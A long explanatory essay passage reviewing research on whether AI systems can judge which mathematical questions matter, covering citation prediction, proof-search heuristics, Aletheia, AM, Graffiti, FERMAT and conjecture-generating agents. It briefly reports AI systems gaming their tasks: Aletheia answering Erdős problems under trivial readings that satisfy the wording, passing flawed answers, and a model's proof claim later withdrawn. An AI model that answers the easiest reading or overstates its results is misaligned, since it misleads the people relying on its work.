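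Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations summed over all future years. They can measure citations only over a much shorter period, and they acknowledge that some important papers receive few at first. This delay can be very long in mathematics, as Hadamard's examples show. Citations also mix praise with usefulness, since a mathematician may cite a paper because a proof depends on it or because everyone in the field cites it. So the study shows only that models can predict a mixture of praise and usefulness over a fairly short period, when the difference between papers is large. Someone choosing between two promising questions will often face a smaller difference.

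Some of the models' written reasoning resembles look-ahead. In one example, the model predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would receive more citations than one on generating training data, because methods of generating data change quickly and algorithms last longer. This is a forecast of what other researchers will do. But a model can also write such an argument to support an answer it reached by taste, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which kind of thinking produced the choice.

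### Remembering which results became famous

Mishra and colleagues did not test whether the models had seen the contest problems before. Memory probably matters less in their study than in the others, because there is probably little public information about how interesting people find each problem. But there is a lot about how hard contest problems are, and most models' ratings of interest closely followed their ratings of difficulty.

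Gangloff hid the names of theorems, but a model could still recognise Fermat's little theorem from its statement. Gangloff therefore also took the curated lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025 and tried to predict which theorems people would add later. The language model did very well, with AUROCs between 0.845 and 0.891. But most of the added theorems were already classics, such as Roth's theorem on evenly spaced sequences of three numbers, so, as Gangloff recognises, this mostly tests knowledge of the canon.

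Papers that the model cannot have read make a better test. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the model's release, and again used the model to predict which results the authors would state in their introductions. If the model had relied on memory, it should have done worse than on older papers, but its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.702. Gangloff attributes the rise to more complete files for the recent papers. This is good evidence that the model can identify what authors consider important without remembering it. It doesn't show whether the model can predict usefulness, because the test of later citations used papers from 2010 to 2018, and the model may have read the papers that cited them.

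Tong and colleagues tested their models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, using citations counted in July 2026. Qwen3-30B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 77.9% to 86.5% after training, though the percentages imply that only about 100 of the pairs were mathematical. The gains remained on papers published after the base models were released, so the models cannot have memorized those papers' citation counts. They could still have learned which topics were becoming popular in 2024 and predicted that the trend would continue. This is a legitimate way to predict citations in 2026, but it would fail when a new idea changed what mattered.

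### Predicting value without valuing it

The user of a model that predicts citations supplies the preference, as with the model that could rank questions by either their worth to number theory or their press coverage. Even perfect predictions would be as useful to a speculator who bet on citation counts as to a mathematician who wanted her field to flourish.

Tong and colleagues rewarded their model equally for correct answers whether the winning paper was deep or merely fashionable, which gave it no evident reason to want either kind of paper to exist. They also used a trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. This is closer to valuing, because its training favours ideas with high predicted impact. But the second model could have learned which ideas score well without preferring a future in which people take them up.

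*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates assessing a research proposal from valuing it. Its system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and then applies weights learned for a particular researcher. Two researchers who accept the same scores can therefore prefer different proposals. Suppose proposal A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, and proposal B scores 2 and 4. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality will prefer A, by 12 to 8. One who gives generality twice the weight of novelty will prefer B, by 10 to 9.

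Fan and colleagues tested the system mainly on quantum research, where seven researchers each compared 15 pairs of proposals. The system learned to reproduce opposite preferences over the same pair. It can do this only because its weights are information about other people and can be swapped for another set when it serves a different researcher. A machine can thus represent a preference in detail without having it. Fan and colleagues used later evidence of how proposals had fared only in training, but they did not control for what the underlying language model might have memorized.

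Their researchers seem to have differed more than Gangloff's authors did. The two studies measure different things in different fields, but one possible explanation is that people agree more about which finished results matter than about what to work on next. If so, a model that learned its taste from finished results would have learned the judgments mathematicians share, but would still need someone's preferences, or its own, to choose between questions.

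## How do mathematicians and programs decide to drop a line of attack?

A mathematician may choose only a few big questions in her career, but while working on one she has to decide every week whether to spend more time on her current method. This decision is easier to study than the choice of a question, because programs that search for proofs make it thousands of times and their designers have written down the rules for making it.

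### When more thinking is worth its cost

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when a program should stop thinking and act. They treated a piece of thinking as an action like any other, with a cost and a benefit. The benefit is the improvement it makes to the final choice, so

value of computation = E[max V′] − max V − cost.

Here V is the current estimate of each option's worth, V′ is the estimate after further computation, max takes the highest estimate among the options, and E averages over the computation's possible results. The program should keep computing only while this number is positive.

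Suppose a mathematician has time to fully try only one of two methods. The one she has been using has a 0.3 chance of giving a proof, an untried one has a 0.2 chance, and the proof is worth 100. After a week of checking, she would revise the chance for her current method to either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. She would keep the method at 0.5 and switch at 0.1. Her expected return becomes ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35, up from 30, so she should do the checking if a week of her time is worth less than 5 on the same scale.

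As with testing a long shot, the check is useless if neither result would change her choice. The calculation doesn't include the months she has already spent.

But working out the value of thinking also takes thinking. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by approximating. Their programs evaluated one step of thought at a time, as if they would act right after it. If a week's work cannot change the choice but three months' work could, as is often the case in mathematics, such a program assigns no value to the first week and can stop too soon.

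### Leaving without a forecast

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published a rule for when an animal should leave a patch of food. A bird in a berry bush finds fewer berries per minute the longer it stays, and flying to another bush takes time. Charnov showed that the bird should leave when its current feeding rate falls to its average rate over the whole habitat, including flying time.

Suppose the bird collects 6√t berries in t minutes, and the next bush is 4 minutes away. If it stays 4 minutes, it gets 12 berries in 8 minutes, or 1.5 a minute overall. By then its rate in the bush, 3/√t, has also fallen to 1.5 a minute. Leaving after 1 minute would give 1.2 a minute overall, and leaving after 9 would give about 1.38. If the next bush were 9 minutes away, the bird should stay 9 minutes.

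The bird needs only its present rate and a memory of its usual one, so it doesn't have to predict anything about the next bush. Real animals seem to do something similar, according to *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly of research on why people stick to what they have started. Peirce's advice to researchers is similar, but his researcher had to know what a second study would initially yield.

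For a mathematician, flying time is the time it takes to learn new techniques, so the rule implies that she should stay longer with a failing method if the alternatives are far from what she knows. That seems right. But like Peirce's rule, Charnov's rule works best when returns fall off smoothly, and a proof may yield nothing until the end. Someone who followed the rule strictly would have left the modularity conjecture long before Wiles made useful progress on it.

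Several programs that write proofs in Lean use rules that drop a line of attack without predicting whether it would succeed. Kripner and Straka's *NanoProof* (2026) describes a program that discards any step leading back to a goal it has already met on the way from the theorem. In one run this removed 18% of otherwise valid steps. The program also spends less time on theorems it has never proved or always proves, so most of its effort goes to those it proves only some of the time. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes an inequality-proving program that penalizes a line of attack by 0.06 for each attempt that makes no progress.

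### How a search leaves a branch

Most programs of this kind combine a rule about past effort with an estimate of prospects. They build a tree. The theorem is at the root, each branch is a possible next step, and the program repeatedly walks down from the root to decide where to work next. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

score = Q + c·P·√N/(1+n).

Q is the average value the program has found in that branch so far. P is the probability that a network gave the step before any search, based on its earlier training. N is the total number of visits to all the branches at the fork, n is the number of visits to this one, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to exploring.

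Suppose one branch tries induction and another tries contradiction, with c = 1 and N = 50. Induction has Q = 0.30, P = 0.6 and n = 40, and contradiction has Q = 0.20, P = 0.4 and n = 10. Since √50 is about 7.07, the scores are

induction: 0.30 + 0.6 × 7.07/41 = 0.40
contradiction: 0.20 + 0.4 × 7.07/11 = 0.46.

The program switches from induction to another approach, even though induction has better results so far and the network initially rated it higher. Induction has already had 40 visits, so one more would probably add little information.

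If neither Q changes, the program visits contradiction four times and then returns to induction, because each visit raises n and shrinks the bonus for exploring. The program never rules out a branch for good, so it doesn't abandon a line of attack in the ordinary sense. The search ends when the program finds a proof or runs out of the time a person allotted.

The formula roughly follows Russell and Wefald in favouring work where the answer is still uncertain, but it doesn't calculate how much a visit would improve the final choice. Its uncertainty bonus depends only on visit counts and P, so a branch with two visits gets the same bonus whether their results were puzzling or plainly hopeless.

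A chess program must commit to a move, but a prover never has to, so it can return to an earlier point in a proof and try a step it hadn't thought of before. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a program that chooses between trying a new step from a partial proof and moving on to one of its existing continuations by scoring each option. The score for trying a new step falls with each new attempt from that point. When Lean rejects a proof, the program keeps the steps before the error as a new starting point.

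### What the value estimate predicts

The formula depends on Q, which depends on an estimate the program has learned. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that works in Lean. With a companion program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024). DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

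Kripner and Straka's search closely follows AlphaProof's, and they explain how such a program learns its estimate. The program tries to prove many theorems. When it finds a proof, it labels each goal along the way with the negative of the proof's depth from that point on. If a step splits a goal into two cases, one needing 3 more steps and the other 5, the cases get −3 and −5. The original goal gets −6, since depth counts the split and then only the longer case. A network then learns to predict the label from the goal alone. As its estimates improve, the search finds more proofs for it to learn from.

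*Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar estimate into the Q of the selection formula. A branch that should take k steps to finish gets γ^(k−1), where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a branch three steps from the end gets 0.81 and a branch six steps away gets 0.59. When a step splits a goal into parts, the program must prove all of them, so it works first on the part that looks hardest. This is a sensible way to drop a line of attack early, because if the hard part fails, any work on the easy parts would have been wasted.

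The estimate is a forecast, because the network is trained to predict the length of a proof that the program later completed. The network produces the estimate at once, without simulating any steps, so on its own it is closer to taste than to look-ahead. The look-ahead comes from the search, which tries steps in Lean and finds which goals they lead to. Together, the network and the search fit the definition of outcome-directed cognition, since the program predicts what would follow from each step and prefers short proofs to long ones. That preference came from the designers, who chose to reward short proofs. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, the reward function in this sort of training defines the task.

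But this forecast is an odd basis for deciding when to give up. Wang and colleagues train only on successful proofs, and Kripner and Straka's program likewise stores only the proofs it completes. The network learns how long a proof will be if there is one, but its training data include no labels for goals that cannot be proved. A dead end that resembles a goal four steps from completion will therefore get about −4. The program then discovers the dead end as its attempts fail and its visits to that goal accumulate. An archive that holds only the questions people chose to pursue presents the same difficulty.

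Others define value differently. In chess and Go programs, according to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), the network learns to match the result of the game, so losses count as much as wins. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines the ideal value of a partial proof as the probability that it ends in a valid one, which drops to zero at the first error. The definition in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) is the most useful for deciding when to drop a branch, because it measures the chance that a move leads to a proof within the time remaining. A branch that needs twelve more steps may be the best one when twenty are left, but it has no value when only ten are left.

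Training can also lead a program to visibly drop fewer lines of attack. Wang and colleagues found that as their program learned, it made fewer search decisions, stated more useful intermediate claims, and did more in each step. Lean's automatic solvers had taken over some of the trial and error within single steps, and some was no longer needed.

### How language-model systems stop

Aletheia, another DeepMind system, works in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean. One part writes a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it. If the checker finds minor faults, the solution goes to the reviser, but if it finds a critical flaw, the system writes a new solution (Google DeepMind, 2026). The process ends when the checker approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). If it reaches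 the limit, Aletheia gives no answer.

It gives no answer quite often, and more often on harder problems.

| Problems | Answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad level | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| First Proof | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6, by majority of experts |
| Erdős problems listed as open | 212 of 700 | 31.5% of the 200 that graders could settle |

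Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the First Proof figures in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* and note that experts disagreed about one of the six. By contrast, OpenAI's model attempted all ten problems, including the one on which the company later withdrew its claim, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The Aletheia researchers suspect that many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving power for accuracy (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI's Olympiad model also reported that it could not solve the hardest problem, according to an investor's account, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

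These refusals are less like a mathematician's decision to give up than they appear. The checker judges whether the current solution is correct, but nothing in the process estimates whether another ten attempts would succeed, and the limit is the same for a near miss as for a hopeless case. The filter is also less reliable where people need it most. On the Erdős problems, it let through 137 fundamentally flawed answers, although a weaker underlying model produced them.

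Starting again does seem to help. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered properly to Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model without this cycle of checking and restarting. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computing. The comparison favours Aletheia, because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved. The researchers suggest that a long chain of reasoning may act as false support for its own conclusion, making a model more likely to accept an error after it has produced an argument for it. If so, language models have something like the attachment to a favourite idea that Peirce complained about in researchers, and a separate checker avoids it because it has not read the argument that led to the error. The researchers also offer a more ordinary explanation, that training rewards guessing.

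The record of which approaches AI systems abandoned in their most famous results of 2026 is poor. OpenAI has not published the reasoning traces behind its ten August proofs (Willison, 2026), so nobody outside the company can check which approaches the model dropped or why. Alpöge's dates for his work on the Riemann hypothesis show a move away from existing methods within two weeks, but not whether he or Claude gave up on them, or why.

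### Why stubbornness can pay

People don't follow the rules described so far, which all require justifying persistence hour by hour. Holton and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their goal after learning the costs, even though they had not yet put anything into it. Psychologists usually call this a bias.

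The review argues that it often makes sense to keep pursuing a goal without reconsidering it. Reconsidering takes effort, as does switching between ways of thinking about a problem. A settled goal also protects a long project from passing temptations. Some things people value are too remote to guide day-to-day work. Someone may take up football for the company and exercise, but once a game starts she plays to win, and playing to win makes the game worthwhile. Similarly, a mathematician may pick a conjecture because it matters to her field, then work on it for ten years because she wants to prove it.

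A simple calculation illustrates the first of these reasons. Suppose a mathematician needs four weeks of unbroken work to tell whether a method is any good, and at the end of each week there is an even chance that some rival method will look more attractive for no good reason. If she ignores the rivals, she finishes her test in four weeks. If she always moves to whatever looks best, she will take 15 weeks on average to finish testing even one method. If the rivals looked better for good reasons, though, she would lose a lot by ignoring them.

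Designers of proof programs have also faced the problem of when to drop a line of attack. *LEVER* (2026) describes a prover that breaks a theorem into smaller goals, forecasts how much each will add to the proof's expense, length or outside citations, depending on the aim, and decides whether to keep the breakdown or draw up a new one. When it was looking for proofs that cite little from outside their own subject, it at first assumed that every unproved goal would need no outside citations. A new breakdown therefore always looked better than the current one, so the program kept redrawing. The designers fixed this by assuming four outside citations for every open goal. When the aim was a cheap or short proof, they added a margin, based on how much a goal's expense or length varies from one try to the next, to stop the program from redrawing over small differences.

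People seem to be selectively stubborn. In another study that Holton and colleagues describe, participants working towards a goal increasingly ignored news about the alternatives but still noticed when their own goal lost value, rather like Charnov's bird watching the bush it is in. People are also much more flexible about means than about ends. Someone who has decided to make lasagne will drive to another shop for pasta sheets before considering a different dinner.

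The review describes a task with several stages in which people tended to pick a goal by habit, based on what had been rewarding before, and then planned flexibly to reach it. If mathematicians do the same, they choose questions by taste and use planning to choose their methods, so evidence of careful planning in a proof is little help in explaining why its author wanted to prove the theorem.

### What dropping a method reveals

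A single dropped method is almost no evidence of a goal, because stopping doesn't require a forecast. A bird can simply leave a bush, and a program can stop when a penalty builds up or a counter reaches its limit. Whatever stays the same while the methods change can be more informative. If a notebook records twenty failed approaches to one theorem, the best explanation is that the writer was trying to prove it, and the more varied the approaches, the better that explanation is. This is how Soares understands wanting, and on that view persistence through many dropped methods is evidence of an aim.

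Dropping a line of attack is weaker evidence about whose aim is being pursued. In tree search the theorem is the root of the tree, so the program can't switch to a different one. When Claude tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and none of them worked, it stayed on the hypothesis because Sumner had named it in his request, and it kept working because he told it to. Wiles also got his theorem from someone else, but for most of the seven years he worked on it, nobody was telling him to continue.

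A prompt can also specify a program's aim less precisely than it seems to. Of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a reading of the question that Erdős plainly did not intend, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues report that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. A mathematician who cared about the original question would have noticed that the answer was too easy and gone back to the wording. Aletheia dropped the hard question while still satisfying the wording, which suggests that only the wording had set its aim.

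Claude's August run is harder to explain by the prompt alone, because the model ended with a better bound on the zeros, which means it changed its aim as well as its method. But a request to "take a real stab" at a problem allows for partial results.

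## What have programs that set their own questions shown?

Claude's better bound on the zeros of the zeta function was a by-product of a request to prove something else. Since the 1970s, people have also built programs specifically to come up with mathematical concepts or questions. One of them produced conjectures that leading mathematicians spent time on, even though it did not forecast what a conjecture would lead to. But people supplied most of the standards these programs use to evaluate questions, and mathematicians have assessed surprisingly few of the results.

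### AM and its rules of thumb

Lenat (1976) describes AM, a program that began with the definitions of 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality, and had no information about numbers or proof. Each concept had 25 slots, for things like examples, generalisations and worth, and most were blank. AM kept an agenda of tasks, each to fill in a slot of a concept, with reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly attempted the task with the best reasons.

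The reasons came from about 250 rules of thumb Lenat had written. Some rules proposed tasks, and others detected patterns or estimated how interesting a concept was. AM discarded the dull ideas and gave the most interesting ones their own blank slots, which created more tasks.

Early on, AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of Lenat's rules is that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting. So AM weakened "is equal to" into "has the same length as", which is the beginning of the idea of number. Another rule is to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication leads from a number to its divisors. A third is to look at whatever gives the most extreme results, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also proposed studying numbers with unusually many divisors,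 which Srinivasa Ramanujan had done in 1915.

AM went on to conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way, though it could not prove anything. It reached pairs of primes that differ by 2 in an unusual way, by looking for two primes that add up to a third. One of the two must be 2, because two odd primes have an even sum, which can't be prime. The other prime and the sum therefore differ by 2.

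Lenat reported that AM found nothing new to mankind purely on its own, although it inspired a little new mathematics. He judged its findings himself, and he thought people could judge a new concept worthwhile only in hindsight. That standard favours a program that arrives at famous ideas, and it would be little use for judging an idea nobody had met before.

AM eventually stopped finding much. In *EURISKO*, Lenat blames its "ultimate failure" on its inability to discover new rules of thumb. Rules written with sets in mind were less useful once AM moved on to numbers. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls such rules "compiled hindsight", which would also fairly describe trained taste.

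Lenat tried to make a successor, Eurisko, invent rules in the way AM had invented concepts, but this was much harder than he expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and Brown offered an explanation that also linked AM's success to its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by making small changes to those programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often gives another useful concept.

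Equality of lists is an example. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of one equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition on first elements leaves a test for whether two lists have the same length. Rules of thumb are not so closely related to Lisp, so small changes to a good rule almost always produced a useless one.

If this explanation is right, AM needed less judgement than it seemed to, because good concepts were common where it was searching. Lenat's own experiments fit this explanation. AM withstood many kinds of "de-tuning" of its ratings, but removing or adding a few key starting concepts, such as equality, made an enormous difference. It was almost as productive in plane geometry when Lenat gave it a couple of dozen concepts from that field.

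The experiments stopped too soon to settle the matter. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the generation of automated super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise had not appeared.

### Graffiti and its short memory for the obvious

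In the mid-1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, began writing Graffiti, a program that proposes inequalities between measurements of graphs, which are networks of points with lines between some of them. Graffiti stores a collection of graphs and their measurements. It keeps a proposed inequality only if it holds for every stored graph and gives a tighter bound for at least one of them than every conjecture already kept. Fajtlowicz called this rule the Dalmatian heuristic.

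Suppose the program is looking for lower bounds on a graph's independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. It has three graphs, with independence numbers 3, 4 and 5. It has kept one conjecture, which gives them lower bounds of 3, 2 and 2.

| Candidate | Bounds for the three graphs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 2 | Keep, because it is stronger for the second graph |
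| Second | 2, 2, 2 | Drop, because it adds nothing |
| Third | 4, 3, 2 | Drop, because it is false for the first graph |

When a mathematician finds a counterexample to a kept conjecture, the new graph joins the collection and the conjecture goes.

One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the graph's independence number. Both are 1 when every point is joined to every other, so the inequality can't be improved without excluding that case. Fan Chung, a leading graph theorist, published a proof in 1988. Graffiti also proposed that the number of colours needed to colour a graph, so that joined points differ, is at most the rank of a certain matrix that describes the graph. A mathematician had already suggested this in the 1970s, and Noga Alon and Paul Seymour disproved it in 1989. Paul Erdős also worked on Graffiti's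 conjectures, which prompted dozens of papers in all.

The months mathematicians spend on a question are better evidence that it is interesting than any rating. By that standard, Graffiti produced good questions without look-ahead or training. Its rule compares a candidate with what the program already holds, as the compression criterion does, but takes little enough computation to apply.

Graffiti made only part of the choice, though. Fajtlowicz decided which measurements it would compare, and mathematicians picked from hundreds of conjectures the ones they thought worth their time. Someone selected the successes people remember, just as someone selected the proofs that AI companies published. A program that offers hundreds of statements can be useful to a mathematician with good judgment even if it is bad at identifying which ones matter.

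### FERMAT: evolving a measure of interest

Simon Colton's program HR, which followed AM, invented concepts and conjectures using hand-written measures of interest. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built on HR's methods but tried to learn the measure instead. Their environment, FERMAT, represents everything found so far as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. At each step, a program can make a new definition from old ones, propose a conjecture, or use an automatic prover to try to settle one.

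There are nine rules for making definitions. One turns "x times z equals y" into "there is some z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Another counts how many things satisfy a condition, and here it gives the number of divisors of y. A third fixes a value, and fixing the number of divisors at 2 gives the primes.

The researchers listed well-known concepts in advance, and the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the program makes one of them and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are too rare to guide a search. So a separate scoring function I(m, S) rates each new item m, given the current state of the theory S, and the program uses the ratings to decide what to work on. The researchers looked for the function that would earn the most reward over a whole run:

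I* = the I that maximises E[Σ γᵗ R(t)],

where R(t) is the reward at step t, γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards, and E averages over runs.

Each scoring function is a short Python program. A language model writes variations on some of the best ones so far, and the researchers test each variation in FERMAT and keep the ones that rediscover the most. Their method, EvoAbstract, also has a language model pick out useful parts of the successful programs and put them in a library for later programs to use. An existing method, FunSearch, evolves programs in the same way but without the library.

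*Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*, an online summary of the work, reports the average number of concepts that each method recovered per run from a list of 180 for number theory and a list of 67 for a number system with 27 elements.

| Starting concepts | Random choice | Best of HR's measures | FunSearch | EvoAbstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, "next number" and equality | 4.68 | 8.23 | 10.23 | 9.62 |
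| Basic arithmetic | 4.44 | 8.55 | 22.41 | 23.98 |
| The 27-element system | 2.33 | 5.38 | 11.34 | 9.82 |

The learned measure led the program from zero, "next number" and equality to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When the program started from basic arithmetic, it reached the primes. In the 27-element system, it defined the sum of three copies of an element but did not go on to conjecture that this sum is always zero.

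The column for random choice gives the comparison that AM lacked. Starting from the barest concepts, random choice recovered more than half as many as the best hand-written measure, which suggests that Lenat and Brown were right that the neighbourhood of elementary concepts is rich. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved measures recovered about five times as many as random choice, and the richness of the neighbourhood can't explain that difference. EvoAbstract's library helped only when starting from basic arithmetic, and FunSearch did better from the other two starting points.

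This is strong evidence that a program can learn which elementary concepts lead to others that people value. But the program scored points only for matching concepts on a list that people had made, so a new concept would have scored zero whether it was deep or dull. The researchers also compared the methods using the same kind of score that drove the evolution, and no mathematician rated the concepts the program found outside the list.

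### Questions at the edge of what a prover can do

Self-play provers choose questions based on how often they can prove them. STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, uses one language model as both question-setter and prover. The question-setter reads a known theorem and writes a related statement in Lean, which the prover tries many times to prove. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of three statements and succeeds 0, 2 and 15 times. The statement with no proofs may be false, or far too hard, and the prover learns little from the one with 15. Training therefore pushes the question-setter towards statements like the one with 2 proofs. As the prover improves, statements it could once only just prove become easy, and the question-setter has to write harder ones.

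STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in a large Lean collection, about twice the share proved by the best earlier method. In 2024, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues had gone further, giving a program only the axioms of an area, such as arithmetic or group theory, and no human theorems to imitate. The program learned to pose harder statements and became better at proving theorems that people had written.

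These results show that a program can set useful questions by a standard it derives from its own record. But the questions are useful to the prover as exercises, which seldom interest anyone else. A prover can be just able to prove a statement that is arbitrary and messy. Dong and Ma seem to have seen this danger, because they also selected statements so that the selection as a whole would resemble the human-written problems their prover had not yet solved. People's taste therefore still influenced which statements they selected and, through the collections they tested on, how they measured success.

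The standard would also lead a program that becomes very good away from any question it could answer easily, however much the answer mattered to mathematicians.

### Agents that write research conjectures

More recent systems start from research papers and use language models throughout. Their makers want conjectures that a mathematician might work on, so it matters a great deal who judged the conjectures.

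*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each conjecture with part of an argument for or against it, called a mechanism, and records what the mechanism requires, what it proves and what gap remains. In one example, two versions of an optimisation algorithm step from the same point but use different functions to measure distance. If, throughout some region, the first function has curvature of at least μ and the curvatures of the two functions differ by at most ε, then the two steps end no further apart than ε/μ times the length of the second step. For example, if μ is 2, ε is 0.1 and the second step has length 1, the ends are at most 0.05 apart. The argument holds only if both steps end inside the region, which nobody has proved yet, so *MECA* records this as the gap.

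One group of agents proposes statements and mechanisms together, and another group checks them. A judge puts the mechanisms in order, allowing each one only if the assumptions or earlier mechanisms supply everything it requires. If the mechanisms prove nothing substantial, the statement goes back for more work. If they seem to prove everything, the system sets the statement aside as possibly solved. The system accepts a conjecture when the mechanisms establish a real part of the argument and leave one to three precise gaps. Before final acceptance, an agent that has not seen the mechanisms attacks the statement and assesses how valuable a proof, a refutation or partial progress would be.

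Long and colleagues tested MECA on 20 papers that appeared after 2023. For each one, they gave MECA seven earlier papers on the same subject, and an evaluator compared its conjectures with the paper's actual result. MECA scored 69.0 out of 100 on average, against 48.0 for a simpler system that drafted conjectures and revised them five times. In the main text, Long and colleagues describe the evaluator only as independent, so it could be a person or a model.

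What mathematicians later proved is a good standard because it is a matter of fact rather than opinion. But the researchers chose each set of seven papers knowing where the subject had gone, so they had partly chosen the direction themselves. If the underlying language models' training data included the later papers, that would also have raised the scores, perhaps for both systems.

In a separate test, Long and colleagues gave 100 of MECA's conjectures to an automated prover for five hours each, without the mechanisms. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unsettled. The researchers attribute 44 of the 54 to technical difficulty and the other 10 to faults such as missing assumptions. So most of the statements were precise enough to work on. But the test did not measure whether anyone wants the answers, and the prover's failure to settle a statement is not evidence that anyone does.

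### A framework for major conjectures

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, seek much more ambitious conjectures, ones that would reorganise a field as the Riemann hypothesis has. OpenAI's GPT Pro looks for areas with stable patterns and partial results but no full explanation, and proposes conjectures there. Prompted as a critic, it then scores each conjecture out of 10 for how fundamental, new and potentially significant it is. Finally, the researchers write each conjecture in Lean and check that it is well formed, that Lean's library does not already contain it, and that a standard automatic tactic cannot prove it.

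All 20 candidates passed all the Lean checks, but the Lean statements contain almost no mathematics. The highest-scoring candidate, about random systems of constraints, becomes a statement that any object in a class named "C013.object_class", with certain named properties, has the relation named "C013.relation". These labels can stand for anything, so no library could contain the statement and no tactic could prove it. Passing therefore shows only that the template was filled in, though the researchers treat it as a good sign.

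Two of the 20 candidates are titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List". Neither is a conjecture, so their scores of 2 out of 10 on all three counts seem fair, but they passed the same checks as the rest.

The only remaining evidence is the scores GPT Pro gave its own proposals, which were not all favorable and ranged from 2 to 9. Wong and colleagues report no ratings by mathematicians and no comparison with what the same model would propose if simply asked. These scores deserve little weight, since language models were poor judges of which of their own contest problems people would like.

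### How theorems build on one another

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, ran the most careful comparison. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a research paper and asked for one new conjecture that an expert would consider worth working on. In one condition, the model had to build a graph as it read. Each point is a theorem, with its setting, assumptions and conclusion. Each arrow records what changed between an earlier theorem and a later one, and what new idea the change needed. In the other condition, it could use any method. Both conditions had the same tools and limits of $7, 150 steps and an hour.

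One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses from the positions (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on, a pattern that comes from the golden ratio. The paper proves that if you relabel finitely many positions as won or lost, then far enough along, the pattern only shifts by a whole number.

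Both agents examined whether the same was true of a wider family of games and found that whole-number shifts did not fit. The agent without the graph treated this as the limit of the pattern, returned to the original game, tested 406 alterations and proposed a refinement. The agent with the graph recorded the failure and kept following references. It found, two citations away, a 2009 theorem by Urban Larsson showing that a special kind of alteration to these wider games produces a fractional shift. It then conjectured that every finite alteration of every game in the family produces a shift it could calculate, which would cover both known theorems.

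The agent read further because of its failed candidate. It was following instructions to record its candidates and use them to decide what to read, although its behavior looks much like a mathematician deciding not to give up on an approach.

Three other language models compared pairs of conjectures from 30 papers, seeing each pair in both orders, and judged which conjecture would contribute more to the research community if someone pursued it. Of the 90 verdicts, 50 favoured the conjecture made with the graph, 29 favoured the one from free working, and 11 changed with the order. The graph's conjectures won 63% of the verdicts that did not change. The judges rated them more significant and more ambitious but less likely to be true. In terms of expected return, the graph seems to have raised the conjectures' value and lowered their chance of success, both by unknown amounts.

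The margin is also less certain than it looks, because three judges reading the same pair are likely to agree, so their verdicts are not independent. When the researchers counted each paper once, the range of uncertainty around the 63% was 47% to 79%, which includes an even split. When they gave both kinds of agent the same papers to read, the graph still came out ahead, but its lead was again small enough to be due to chance.

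The only judge was a mathematician who had co-written 12 of the 30 papers and compared the two conjectures for each of those 12 without being told which was which. The judge preferred the graph's conjecture 8 times and the other 4. Choosing at random would give at least 8 out of 12 about one time in five. The judge may well have been one of the study's authors, since Krashen's published work includes papers on the list. That would matter less than usual because the comparison was blind, but the study still lacks a clearly outside opinion.

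None of the conjectures has a proof yet. Kambhamettu and colleagues also note that their method favours extensions of known theorems and may miss links between distant areas, which Poincaré thought made up the good combinations.

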